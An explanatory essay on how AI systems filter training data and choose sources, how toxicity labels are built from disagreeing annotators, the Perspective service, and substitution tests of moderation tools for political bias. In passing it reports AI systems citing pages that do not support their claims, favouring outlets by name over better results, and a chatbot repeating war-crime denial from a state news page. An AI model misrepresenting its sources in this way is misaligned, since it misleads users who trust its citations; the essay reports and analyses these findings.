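# Who decides what counts as biased when AI systems choose sources

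## How AI systems choose sources and where labels enter

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Gemini, learns to write by processing trillions of words of text, much of it from the open web. Many of these systems also search the web while they answer a question, and link to some of the pages they find. Training and search both involve choosing sources, because the web holds more text than developers want to train on and a search finds more pages than an answer has room for. Source curation is the choice of which documents go into an AI system's training and which ones the system retrieves, ranks highly or cites.

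No staff could read billions of pages, so curation relies largely on labels. A label is a category or score for a text or an outlet, such as "toxic", "low quality" or "unreliable". It is partly a measurement, but it also depends on a judgment about what counts as toxic or unreliable, and people who disagree about politics tend to disagree about that too. Depending on the system, that judgment may come from a paid worker, a journalist, a company, a volunteer, a government or another AI model.

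### Four points where a document can drop out

AI developers first select sources when they choose training data. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a filter for this at the Chinese company Meituan and published its counts in *CuraWeb*. They started with 184.9 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and removed exact copies, which left 41.4 billion. A blocklist of spam and adult websites removed another 2.3 billion, whatever the individual pages contained. Simple rules about features such as length and symbols cut the total to 34.2 billion. A small AI model had scored every document on several qualities, and the filter removed any that fell below the threshold for writing, coherence, completeness or safety. That left 23.2 billion documents, from which the team then removed near-copies.

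Developers also still use cruder tools. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-language model for phones, uses word lists to catch profanity. OpenAI (2025) has described a first pass that drops entire websites with a reputation for spam or for illegal or harmful content. Outsiders know little about the rest of the commercial filters. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" and lists some kinds of tools, such as keyword rules and classifiers. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is about as general. Neither document defines quality or gives a threshold.

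These filters can remove most of the text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran two standard ones on a sample of Common Crawl and had 13% of the text left after the first and 2.1% after the second, stricter one. Filtering helped small models, but larger models, with enough training, did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of five filtered versions. The researchers measured how well a model predicts text, so the result weakens the case for quality filters but is little evidence about filters meant to keep out abuse. The result also depends on computing power. For an archive of 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), they estimate that dropping the filter would start to help at around 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations.

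Retrieval is the step in which an AI system searches for documents to use in its answer. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries when it uses an outside search provider, and may send further queries after seeing the first results. It then ranks the results by several factors intended to surface "relevant, reliable information", but OpenAI does not list those factors. Google tells website owners that its AI answers use the same ranking and quality systems as its ordinary search, so a page that Google has not indexed cannot appear in them. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* reports Chris Green's analysis of 9,946 ChatGPT searches he captured. One internal pipeline was the primary source in 88.1% of them. The cited pages changed when another pipeline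 took over, and the citations did not show users which pipeline had run.

After pages are ranked, the model chooses which ones to use in its answer, and a website's name can affect that choice as much as the page's contents. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models choose among real search results for products, hotels and research papers. Among results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list, every model favoured some websites and avoided others. The researchers also tested pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer. When a model picked only one of the two, it picked the worse result a median of 68% of the time if that result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, and 2% of the time if the sites were reversed. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but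 Who Do Agents Trust?*, found a similar pattern with news. They showed models pairs of stories with the same content under different outlets' names and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets, and telling models to disregard the source had little effect. These preferences are a by-product of training rather than the result of a written guideline.

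In the last step, the system shows the user a citation, a badge, a warning or nothing. A system may use a page without citing it, and *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) measures this gap as the number of relevant pages visited minus the number cited. When a system does cite a page, the page may not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that 12 produced links that worked more than 94% of the time, but the share of claims that the linked page supported ranged from 24% to 77% depending on the model. Some links now also carry labels. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* announced a "Preferred" mark in AI answers for outlets the user has picked, and wider use of a "Highly Cited" badge on the results page for articles that many others refer to. Neither label is a check on accuracy, because the first reflects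 the user's taste and the second reflects what publishers tend to refer to.

### How a label is made

Most labels start with a written guideline that defines the label. In most classifiers, "toxicity" means roughly how likely readers are to find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. This definition is a choice, because a guideline could instead define toxicity by whether a comment is unfair or harms the people it describes. That would change how a polite but slanderous comment scores compared with a rude but true one.

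Next, someone applies the guideline. This may be annotators, whom a company pays or recruits to label individual texts, or a rating service such as NewsGuard, whose journalists score whole outlets. Someone must also decide whose reading counts and what to do when readers differ, since a majority vote discards the minority's labels and an average gives a disputed text a middling score. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's model GPT-4o instead of people for most of this step. It labelled 500,000 documents, and its labels set the standard for good and safe writing.

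Half a million labels do not cover billions of pages, so developers train a classifier, a model that learns from the labelled examples and then labels new texts. It learns whatever the examples have in common, including features nobody meant to reward. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that quality filters with Wikipedia among their training examples tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Whoever picks the examples is judging what good writing is, usually without saying so.

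The classifier gives each text a score, and someone must set the threshold at which the system removes a text, ranks it down or marks it. A strict threshold discards more good pages, while a loose one keeps more bad ones, and developers must judge which mistake is worse because no calculation can settle it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open collection of training text, used an extremely low threshold that removed only plainly noisy web pages. Hand-written rules have thresholds too. At Meituan, the traditional rules would have kept 12.7 billion of 39.1 billion documents, but 34.2 billion remained after the team dropped five rules, loosened three and exempted some subjects.

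Rating a whole outlet also assumes that its record is a fair guide to a particular page. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) proposes replacing the single score with a short, system-written note on each outlet's owners, funding, known leanings and failed fact-checks, for the reader or the model to weigh. He had seen a popular chatbot deny war crimes based on a Syrian state news page, and he notes that developers do not normally expect such systems to distrust what they retrieve. Writing a note still involves choosing which facts to mention, but a reader can dispute a note more easily than a score.

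### False, unreliable, slanted, offensive

Suppose a town council votes five to four to raise the bus fare, and four sources report it. The town newspaper, which has a good record and corrects its mistakes, reports the vote as six to three. An anonymous website that repeats rumours without checking them happens to get the vote right. A passengers' campaign newsletter gets every fact right, as it usually does, but quotes only opponents of the rise. A resident who sat through the meeting and is careful about facts posts an account that is accurate, fair to both sides and full of obscenities.

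The newspaper's report is false, the website is unreliable, the newsletter is slanted and the resident's post is offensive. Each has only one of these faults. A profanity filter would remove the resident's post but keep the newspaper's wrong vote count. A reliability score for outlets would rank the anonymous website lower even though it was right this time, and would miss the newspaper's error.

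The four also apply to different things. Falsity is a property of a statement, while reliability is how far an outlet can be trusted to report accurately, judged by its record. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) adds that content can lack credibility without being false. Many of the systems it covers detect separate signals, such as factuality, bias or persuasion techniques, and then combine them into one score, so a reader can no longer tell which fault lowered it.

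Slant is harder to define because it has to be measured against something. *Breaking down bias* (Burkholder and Phillips, 2022), by two librarians, describes bias as a departure from a baseline that stands in for objective reality. Researchers have used at least three baselines: a balance of viewpoints, the norms of a profession such as journalism, and what comparable outlets do. The same newsletter can be biased by one baseline and ordinary by another. An outlet's political leaning, its place on a left-to-right scale, therefore always depends on a specific rater or method. Burkholder and Phillips don't think bias always disqualifies a source, because a reader who knows which side the newsletter takes can allow for it.

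Whether text is offensive depends on an audience or a rule. Unsafe text is similar, since a developer might not want a model to learn instructions for making a poison even if they are accurate, well-sourced and neutral.

### One search, three rankings

A user asks why the council raised the fare. The search finds five pages, but the answer has room for only four. The numbers below are invented. Relevance and reliability are scored from 0 to 100, and the last column is their product divided by 100.

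| Page | Relevance | Reliability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's blog | 95 | 58 | 55.1 |
| Local newspaper | 85 | 75 | 63.8 |
| Regional broadcaster | 80 | 85 | 68.0 |
| Passengers' campaign | 70 | 65 | 45.5 |
| Transport authority's statistics | 60 | 95 | 57.0 |

Each rule hides a different page:

| Rule | Order of the pages shown | Page the user never sees |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance alone | Blog, newspaper, broadcaster, campaign | Transport authority's statistics |
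| Relevance times reliability | Broadcaster, newspaper, statistics, blog | Passengers' campaign |
| Reliability of at least 60, then relevance | Newspaper, broadcaster, campaign, statistics | Resident's blog |

The cut-off is the most sensitive of the three to changes in the reliability score. If the blog scored two points higher for reliability, it would go from not appearing to ranking first, and would displace the statistics page. Under the product rule, the same four pages would appear with or without those two points.

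Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested the product rule on real text in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They gave each type of source a fixed weight: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, and 0.35 for sources the system cannot identify. A blog post therefore has to be 1.8 times as relevant as a government page to rank equally. They chose these weights by hand and do not present them as optimal. On ten health questions, the share of relevant pages in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of planted misleading pages fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the questions. Anyone who can pass off a page as government material gets the 0.90 weight for it.

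*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) instead adds the two scores, as (1 − α) × relevance + α × reliability, where α is a weight between 0 and 1 that no user sees. With the invented scores above, left on their scale of 0 to 100, changing α is enough to reproduce all three results. An α below 0.25 hides the statistics page, an α between 0.25 and about 0.78 hides the campaign, and a higher α hides the blog.

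### Unequal treatment and unequal outcome

People who complain that a system is biased may mean unequal treatment or unequal outcomes. Treatment is unequal when the same text or conduct gets a different label only because it involves a different group or party. Changing only the name in a text and comparing the labels tests for this. Outcomes are unequal when the same rule removes or ranks down more from one group than from another, which can be found by counting the items affected in each group.

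A filter can apply the same rule to every subject and still exclude some subjects more than others. One traditional rule discards pages with too few alphabetic characters, on the assumption that they are garbled. It also discards many mathematics pages, because formulas are mostly symbols. For the Meituan filter, Li and colleagues lowered the required share of alphabetic characters from 0.8 to 0.26 and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the hand-written rules entirely. They gave these subjects special treatment to make the outcome more even. Whether that is fair depends on what one thinks the filter is for.

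Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes can each occur without the other. Suppose the supporters of each of two parties write 1,000 posts in total, and 100 of party A's posts and 50 of party B's break a rule against insults. A filter that catches every breach treats both sides equally but removes 100 posts from A's supporters and 50 from B's. A filter that catches every breach by B's supporters but only half of those by A's removes 50 posts from each side, even though it is twice as strict with B's.

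Song and colleagues note that an AI system may select a website more often without preferring it, since the website's pages may fit the request better or sit higher in the list. They therefore swapped the websites' names while keeping each item's title and content, and found that a favoured name raised the selection rate in every model and domain they tested. Khan and colleagues showed that earlier conclusions about models' political leanings change substantially once one accounts for preferences between outlets. A model that recommends more left-leaning articles may be responding almost entirely to the outlets' names. Swapping the names cannot show why a model favours certain ones.

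Inferring unequal treatment from an unequal outcome requires knowing how often each group broke the rule. That count cannot come from the disputed label. Often no such count exists, and the people who would have to make one disagree about what an insult is.

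## Perspective: toxicity labels when annotators disagree

Perspective is a free online service that scores a comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. News publishers such as the New York Times have used it to moderate readers' comments, and AI developers have used it to choose training text and grade their models' output. It became the usual way to measure toxicity, so the people whose ratings trained it have influenced AI models as well as comment sections.

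### From ratings to a score

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* uses the usual definition of toxicity, rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. According to an archived copy of the page, Jigsaw trained its model on online comments that people had rated on a scale from "Very toxic" to "Very healthy". The model also gives separate scores for things like insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

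*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with Jigsaw's partly published instructions for annotators. Under the definition, a comment has to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive someone away. The instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone, so a rude comment that would drive nobody away can still count as toxic in the training data. It also isn't clear that toxicity drives people away. The paper cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

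Jigsaw intends its toxicity score as the likelihood that readers will find a comment toxic. A score of 0.9 does not mean that the comment is extremely toxic or that nine out of ten annotators objected to it. But Jigsaw set the scale using a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and real forums rarely have that many. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in that collection, or odds of 9 to 1. On a forum where one comment in 20 is toxic, the odds for the same score become 9 to 19, or a chance of about 32%.

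Perspective also scores each text in isolation. A slur gets the same score whether someone uses it as an attack or quotes it to complain about an attack. The scores also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers. According to Hartmann and colleagues, other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version and found 49% fewer toxic prompts. About 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 language models in a public toxicity ranking.

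### Who used it, and what happens when it closes

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to filter language models' training text in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. Using it for both can hide its mistakes. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect as toxic, the filter removes text in that dialect and the model learns less of it. Perspective then gives the model a good score for not writing it.

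Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and tells users not to expect direct help with moving to another one. Nobody will be able to rerun old studies that relied on Perspective after the shutdown, so Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

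Jigsaw's idea of toxicity will outlast the service because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, learned from data that Jigsaw released. With newer tools such as Llama Guard, users instead define toxicity themselves in an instruction to a language model. Some forums have already moved in this direction. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, Discourse, which makes forum software, recommends a feature that uses a language model and adapts to each community.

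### Whose ratings differ

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues paid 17,280 people in the United States to rate 20 comments each. The 107,620 comments came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and five people rated each one on a five-point scale. All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. People would probably disagree less about everyday comments, because the researchers chose many of the comments from the range of Perspective scores where people had disagreed most in a pilot.

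Personal experience and identity made a moderate difference. Based on the odds in the study, if one person had a 30% chance of rating a random comment from this collection as toxic, an otherwise similar person would have about a 41% chance if they were LGBTQ+, 39% if they had been a target of toxic comments, and 44% if religion were very important to them. The chance would be 25% if they had seen toxic comments aimed at others, perhaps because people get used to them. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly, but independents were slightly less likely than liberals to call a comment toxic.

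Kumar and colleagues used the same ratings to test Perspective. Of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or more, the median rater considered only about half toxic. Among the 100 comments where Perspective's score was furthest above the raters', 82% contained profanity that the raters did not mind. One of these, a compliment containing a swear word, scored 0.83. Among the 100 comments where Perspective's score was furthest below the raters', 39% attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people.

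One possible remedy is to let each reader set their own threshold. When Kumar and colleagues fitted a threshold to each person, average accuracy at predicting which comments that person wanted hidden rose from 37% to 68%. Thresholds for age groups raised it only to 44%, and thresholds for political groups did not raise it. The gain from individual thresholds is smaller than it looks because the researchers had chosen the shared threshold mainly to catch unwanted comments, so it hid nearly everything. Their figures imply that hiding nothing would have been right about 65% of the time.

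African American English is the best-known case of a dialect that toxicity classifiers handle badly. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that classifiers built by researchers flag text in this dialect disproportionately often, and Hartmann and colleagues describe the same pattern in Perspective. The cause in Perspective could be who the annotators were, what Jigsaw told them to do or which texts they saw, but Jigsaw has not documented its annotation well enough for outsiders to tell.

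*Annotators with Attitudes*, a 2022 paper by Sap and a different group of colleagues, linked annotators' beliefs and identities to what they label as toxic. Jigsaw lists similar research by its own team, which found that raters' identities made a significant difference to how they labelled comments about identity.

### Members of a group and everyone else

If identity matters, the people a comment is about might be the best judges of it. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ModelCitizens* with posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. They took 2,520 posts from an existing collection of machine-generated text and had a language model write short conversations around them, bringing the total to 6,822. Each post got ratings from three members of the group it was about and three outsiders, drawn from 828 annotators in the United States.

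Members and outsiders disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. But for posts about Asian people, outsiders tended to miss harm that members saw. Relying on members would therefore make a filter stricter for some groups and more lenient for others.

Suvarna and colleagues tested classifiers on 669 posts, treating the members' ratings as correct. Perspective matched those ratings 58.6% of the time and OpenAI's moderation tool 63.6%. About 40% of the posts in the whole collection count as toxic, so a program that labeled every post harmless would have matched about 60% of the time. The posts were machine-written and chosen to be difficult, so Perspective may do better on ordinary comments.

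The researchers also trained one small language model on three sets of labels. It reached 75.2% accuracy with labels from members, 72.3% with labels from outsiders and 74.9% with a majority vote of both. Training on members' labels instead of the majority vote gained only two more correct posts out of 669, even though the test used members' labels. Using only members was therefore almost no better than using a panel in which they already had half the votes, though few annotation projects recruit such a panel.

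### How much of the disagreement comes from groups

Some of that 27.5% would have occurred even if members and outsiders held identical views. Suppose 30% of people in each group consider a certain post toxic. A random panel of three will have a majority for "toxic" about 22% of the time, so two such panels will disagree about 34% of the time. Suvarna and colleagues did find statistically significant differences between members' and outsiders' ratings, but the 27.5% reflects both these differences and chance in who was on each panel.

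Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, tried to separate the two using a measure of how far annotators split into camps. The measure is 0 when ratings cluster around one point on the scale and 1 when they form two separate, equally high peaks. If three people rate a comment 1 out of 5 and two people rate it 5, the measure is 0.67, because the smaller peak is two-thirds as high as the larger one.

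For each comment, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos looked for any group of at least three annotators who were not split among themselves. In two datasets with five or six annotators per comment, one of which was Kumar's, some comments had no such group. For example, if five people give ratings of 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5, every group of three or more is split, so no trait that these annotators share, known or unknown, can fully explain the disagreement.

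They found none in two datasets of chatbot conversations, where each conversation had roughly 70 to 120 annotators. These conversations were probably less divisive. Three people who agree are easy to find in a group that large, but the researchers also found none when they drew random panels as small as five. For the two datasets with only five or six annotators per comment, they suspect that such small panels often lack the people whose shared view would explain a split.

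Next they compared disagreement within each demographic group to disagreement within random groups of the same size. Race had a statistically significant effect in three of the four datasets, but most effects were small. In the chatbot datasets, none was larger than 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. The largest effect in any dataset, 0.53 for transgender annotators in Kumar's data, is based on only 31 cases. The paper's formula and its explanation also conflict about what a positive value means, so the results are better evidence that certain groups differ than of how they differ.

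More annotators per comment would improve estimates, though the gains were small beyond about 20. Many datasets have only three to five. Even a dataset with thousands of annotators, such as Kumar's, can have too few per comment.

### Democrats and Republicans

Politics made little difference in Kumar's data. Similarly, Brittany Solomon and colleagues found in a 2024 *PNAS* study that Democrats and Republicans agree more than they think about which hate speech to censor. If that is right, part of the political fight over moderation comes from each side misjudging the other, and a common standard for hate speech may be easier to reach than it looks.

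Annotators agree less about ordinary political arguments. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, collected ratings of 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. The 753 annotators were split fairly evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. In the general sample, Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove 23% of the comments they considered offensive, and independents wanted to remove 17%. Republicans were slightly stricter than Democrats about comments on guns and slightly more lenient about comments on abortion.

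But the two parties did not necessarily want to remove the same comments. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement about what is offensive. Kappa is 0 when two groups agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Democrats and independents agreed most, with a kappa of 0.43. Agreement was lower on abortion and guns. These results are compatible with those of Solomon and colleagues, since people may well agree about clear cases of hate speech and still disagree about a heated comment on abortion.

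The annotators also guessed what people from the other political groups would find offensive. Democrats and independents agreed fairly well about what would offend Republicans, but they were often wrong. Republicans were the worst at guessing. A panel can therefore be consistent and still misjudge people outside it. This matters because paid annotators may lean one way politically. In the pilot, before the researchers set quotas, 66% of the annotators were Democrats and 23% were Republicans.

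### Careless annotators and vague guidelines

A developer might object that most disagreement is noise. Annotators work fast for little money, and guidelines are often vague. If so, better pay and clearer instructions would solve most of the problem, and nobody would have to choose between annotators' values.

This has some merit. Kumar and colleagues paid a dollar for a task that took a median of 13 minutes, although they screened out people who failed an attention check. Their annotators also found it hard to say what kind of toxicity they were seeing. All five raters chose the same set of categories, such as insult or threat, for only 0.4% of the comments they all considered toxic.

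In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind individual annotators' labels. They used 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. For each annotator, they built a simple model that predicts the person's labels from the conversation's content. They then compared each model's rules with those of a model built on safety experts' labels.

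Some annotators misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, when they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and the guideline did not make clear whether this was good enough.

Better instructions would fix the misunderstanding. They could also fill the gap, but whoever wrote them would have to decide whether a chatbot may leave a harmful remark unchallenged. Clarifying a guideline often means making the value judgment that the annotators disagreed about.

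Other differences were associated with age or education. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject. Millennials were more likely than older annotators to consider this reply unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues also found that most demographic groups had rules for spotting unsafe replies that a majority vote would label safe. These are patterns in one set of conversations, and the researchers do not claim that age or education causes them.

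Two earlier findings also suggest that the disagreement is not all noise. People who have been targets of toxic comments rate more comments as toxic, which random clicking would not easily explain. And if annotators disagreed mainly because they lacked context, adding it should reduce disagreement. When Suvarna and colleagues added conversations to their posts, group members and outsiders disagreed less about posts on Asian and Black people but more about posts on the other six groups. The conversations were machine-written, so real ones might have a different effect.

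### Five votes, counted in different ways

A developer has to turn annotators' disagreement into a label, however much of it is noise. Suppose five annotators rate a comment about a minority. The two who belong to that minority call the comment toxic, and so does one of the other three, making the vote three to two in favor of toxic.

If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, a majority vote labels it toxic. A classifier trained on that label gets the same signal as if all five had agreed. Recording the share of votes, 0.6, preserves the split, but someone then has to decide whether 0.6 is enough to remove the comment.

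Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed another method in 2022, called jury learning. The developer chooses which groups sit on an imaginary jury and in what proportions. A model trained on individual annotators' labels then predicts how the jurors would vote. Suppose it predicts that everyone in the minority and one in three other people would call this comment toxic. A jury of six minority members and six others would then cast 6 + 2 = 8 of its 12 votes for "toxic".

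| Method | Score | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 | Removed | Removed |
| Share of votes | 0.60 | Removed | Kept |
| Jury with no minority members | 0.33 | Kept | Kept |
| Jury with 6 minority members out of 12 | 0.67 | Removed | Kept |
| Jury with 9 minority members out of 12 | 0.83 | Removed | Removed |

A jury would be evenly divided if a quarter of its members came from the minority. At a threshold of 0.5, a jury that mirrored the population would therefore keep the comment if the minority made up less than a quarter of the population. The original panel voted to remove it partly because two of its five members happened to belong to the minority. Jury learning makes the developer choose a proportion but does not determine which one is right.

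Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used real ratings to study the effect of panel composition. They reused Kumar and colleagues' data, so their study is not independent evidence that people disagree. It covers 102,463 comments and 16,221 of the original annotators, and uses a separate question from the same data about whether each comment should be removed.

After adjustment for other traits, the chance of wanting a comment removed was 39% for Asian annotators, 35% for Black annotators and 33% for Hispanic annotators, all higher than for white annotators. It was 33% for women and 30% for men. Women and Asian annotators were more willing to remove comments even though they did not rate them as more toxic than others did. A toxicity score alone therefore does not capture everything people disagree about.

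Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators. For each comment rated by at least one team member, they randomly picked one of those members and followed that person's decision. They measured how much this reduced the toxicity that each group perceived. When the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. On teams that matched the US population, the reduction was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men.

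Some groups still got a smaller reduction than others when the team matched the population. Lesbian, gay and bisexual people got a smaller reduction than others until they made up about 40% of the team, or about 70% when a majority of five moderators decided, because a small group is easily outvoted. Under majority voting, Black people also got a smaller reduction than white people until they made up about 60% of the team. The results for majority votes are less certain because most annotators had not rated most comments, so Chen and Lee had to estimate the missing votes.

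The simulation may also exaggerate how much people gain from having their own group on the team. Each comment had only about five raters, so the person who decided to remove it could also be the only member of their group who had rated its toxicity. Part of the apparent benefit might then come from checking one person's decision against their own rating. The measure also doesn't count comments that were removed but should have stayed. There could be many of these, since outsiders in *ModelCitizens* were more likely to see harm where members saw none than to miss harm that members saw.

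## Moderation systems and unequal treatment of political groups

The substitution test checks whether a moderation system treats groups unequally. The tester puts different groups' names into the same hostile sentence, such as "All [group] are dishonest", and compares the system's scores.

How much a difference in scores matters depends on the filter's threshold. Suppose a filter removes text that scores 0.40 or more. If the same insult scores 0.45 when aimed at one party and 0.35 when aimed at the other, the filter removes the first and keeps the second. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.85, the gap is just as large but the filter removes both. You therefore can't tell from a gap in average scores how many more insults one group will see.

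### OpenAI's filter in January 2023

OpenAI runs a moderation system that scores text for several kinds of harm, including hate, threats and encouragement of self-harm. The early 2023 version was a GPT model that OpenAI had trained to detect breaches of its content policy. When it flagged text, the application using it could block the text, warn the user or close the account.

The best-known substitution test of this system is in *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences for each group, and recorded the average hate score. He got similar results with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives.

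Disabled people, Black people and gay people were near the top of Rozado's ranking of 78 group names, meaning that the system was most likely to treat insults against them as hateful. Women ranked 21st and men 51st. Both parties were near the bottom, with "Democrats" 72nd and "Republicans" 77th, just above "wealthy people" in last place. Rozado saw a tendency to protect groups that the left considers disadvantaged, but he also noted exceptions. The system gave little protection to the elderly, the poor or people without much education, and Democrats ranked higher than Republicans although few people consider Democrats disadvantaged.

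The gap between the parties was fairly small. Rozado tested four party names ("Democrats", "Democrat voters", "Republicans" and "Republican voters"), and the choice of name accounted for 2.4% of the variation in scores, compared with 7.8% for the choice between "women" and "men". The average gap between the parties was therefore at most about 0.3 standard deviations, while the gap between women and men was almost 0.6.

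A system can consistently favor one party even if the party name explains only a small share of the variation in scores. Much of the variation presumably comes from the adjectives, because some are far more insulting than others, so the party name would explain little of it even if every sentence scored slightly higher for Democrats. It would be more useful to know how often the system flagged a sentence about Democrats but passed the same sentence about Republicans, but Rozado's charts for the parties show average scores.

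The ranking also depends on the word used for a group. "Blacks" ranked second and "African Americans" 19th. This may be because classifiers learn which words often appear in abuse, which is why earlier ones often flagged the statement "I'm gay." That could explain why frequent targets of abuse rank high, but not obviously why Democrats scored higher than Republicans. Rozado did not establish the cause, and OpenAI has replaced the version he tested.

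### What artificial sentences leave out

Template sentences allow a clean comparison because they differ in only one word. They are less useful for predicting what a filter will do on a real forum. The test gives every combination of adjective and template equal weight, although people write some of them often and others never. The sentences also have no author or surrounding conversation, and they lack the slang and coded language of real abuse.

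On real text, the sensitivity that gives a group a high score on this test can also cause the filter to remove harmless posts that mention the group, so the test can make a high score look more beneficial than it is. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five moderation services for this problem, including OpenAI's and Perspective. They used seven collections of text, ranging from short user posts to film and television content, and counted only the mistakes on acceptable texts. Their measure divides the share of a group's acceptable texts that a service wrongly flags by the same share for all acceptable texts in the collection. If a service wrongly flags 15% of acceptable texts about women and 10% of all acceptable texts, the result for women is 1.5.

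The services were more likely to flag acceptable text about seven of the nine groups studied than other text. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The reasons varied with the stereotype: the services tended to flag texts about disability for self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions for hate. None of the nine was a political group. If the 2023 filter was more sensitive to the word "Democrats", it may have removed more insults against Democrats and also wrongly flagged more ordinary posts about them.

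### The same sentences in seven systems

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran a much larger substitution test in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. Each of their hostile sentences starts with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and adds a hostile phrase. Most also end with a call to exclude or harm the group. There are 7,668 of these sentences per group, or 958,500 in total, and positive and neutral sentences bring the collection to more than 1.3 million. The groups include 17 ideologies as well as races, religions, occupations and people with particular interests, such as animal rights activists.

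The researchers tested two dedicated moderation services, from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, along with Perspective and four general language models. The general models received a standard instruction to rate hate speech, which did not define the term. Average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service, so a website's choice of system could matter more than which group an insult named.

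The averages for "Christians" and "woke people" show how much the effect of a substitution depends on the system. These are the six systems for which Fasching and Lelkes discuss both groups:

| System | Christians | Woke people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
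| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

All six services scored insults against Christians higher, but the difference was by far the largest in OpenAI's service. This may reflect a rule that protects religion but not ideology, so it is not evidence of favoritism toward the right. Testing for partisan bias would require comparing groups on opposite sides of politics.

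Mistral's service seems the most even-handed, partly because it scores nearly every hostile sentence close to the maximum. It and Perspective were the only systems that gave noticeably higher scores to positive sentences. Mistral's scores for praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members exceeded 0.99, while OpenAI's service gave such sentences 0.03 or less. Fasching and Lelkes count these high scores as false positives, but a moderator who wants to keep praise for the Klan off a forum would prefer Mistral's result.

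Across all seven systems, sentences about race averaged 0.79 and sentences about ideology 0.56. Part of this gap arises because the researchers included slurs as well as neutral names, and slurs against Black people raised the average for race. The gap between categories is therefore harder to interpret than a gap between two neutral names.

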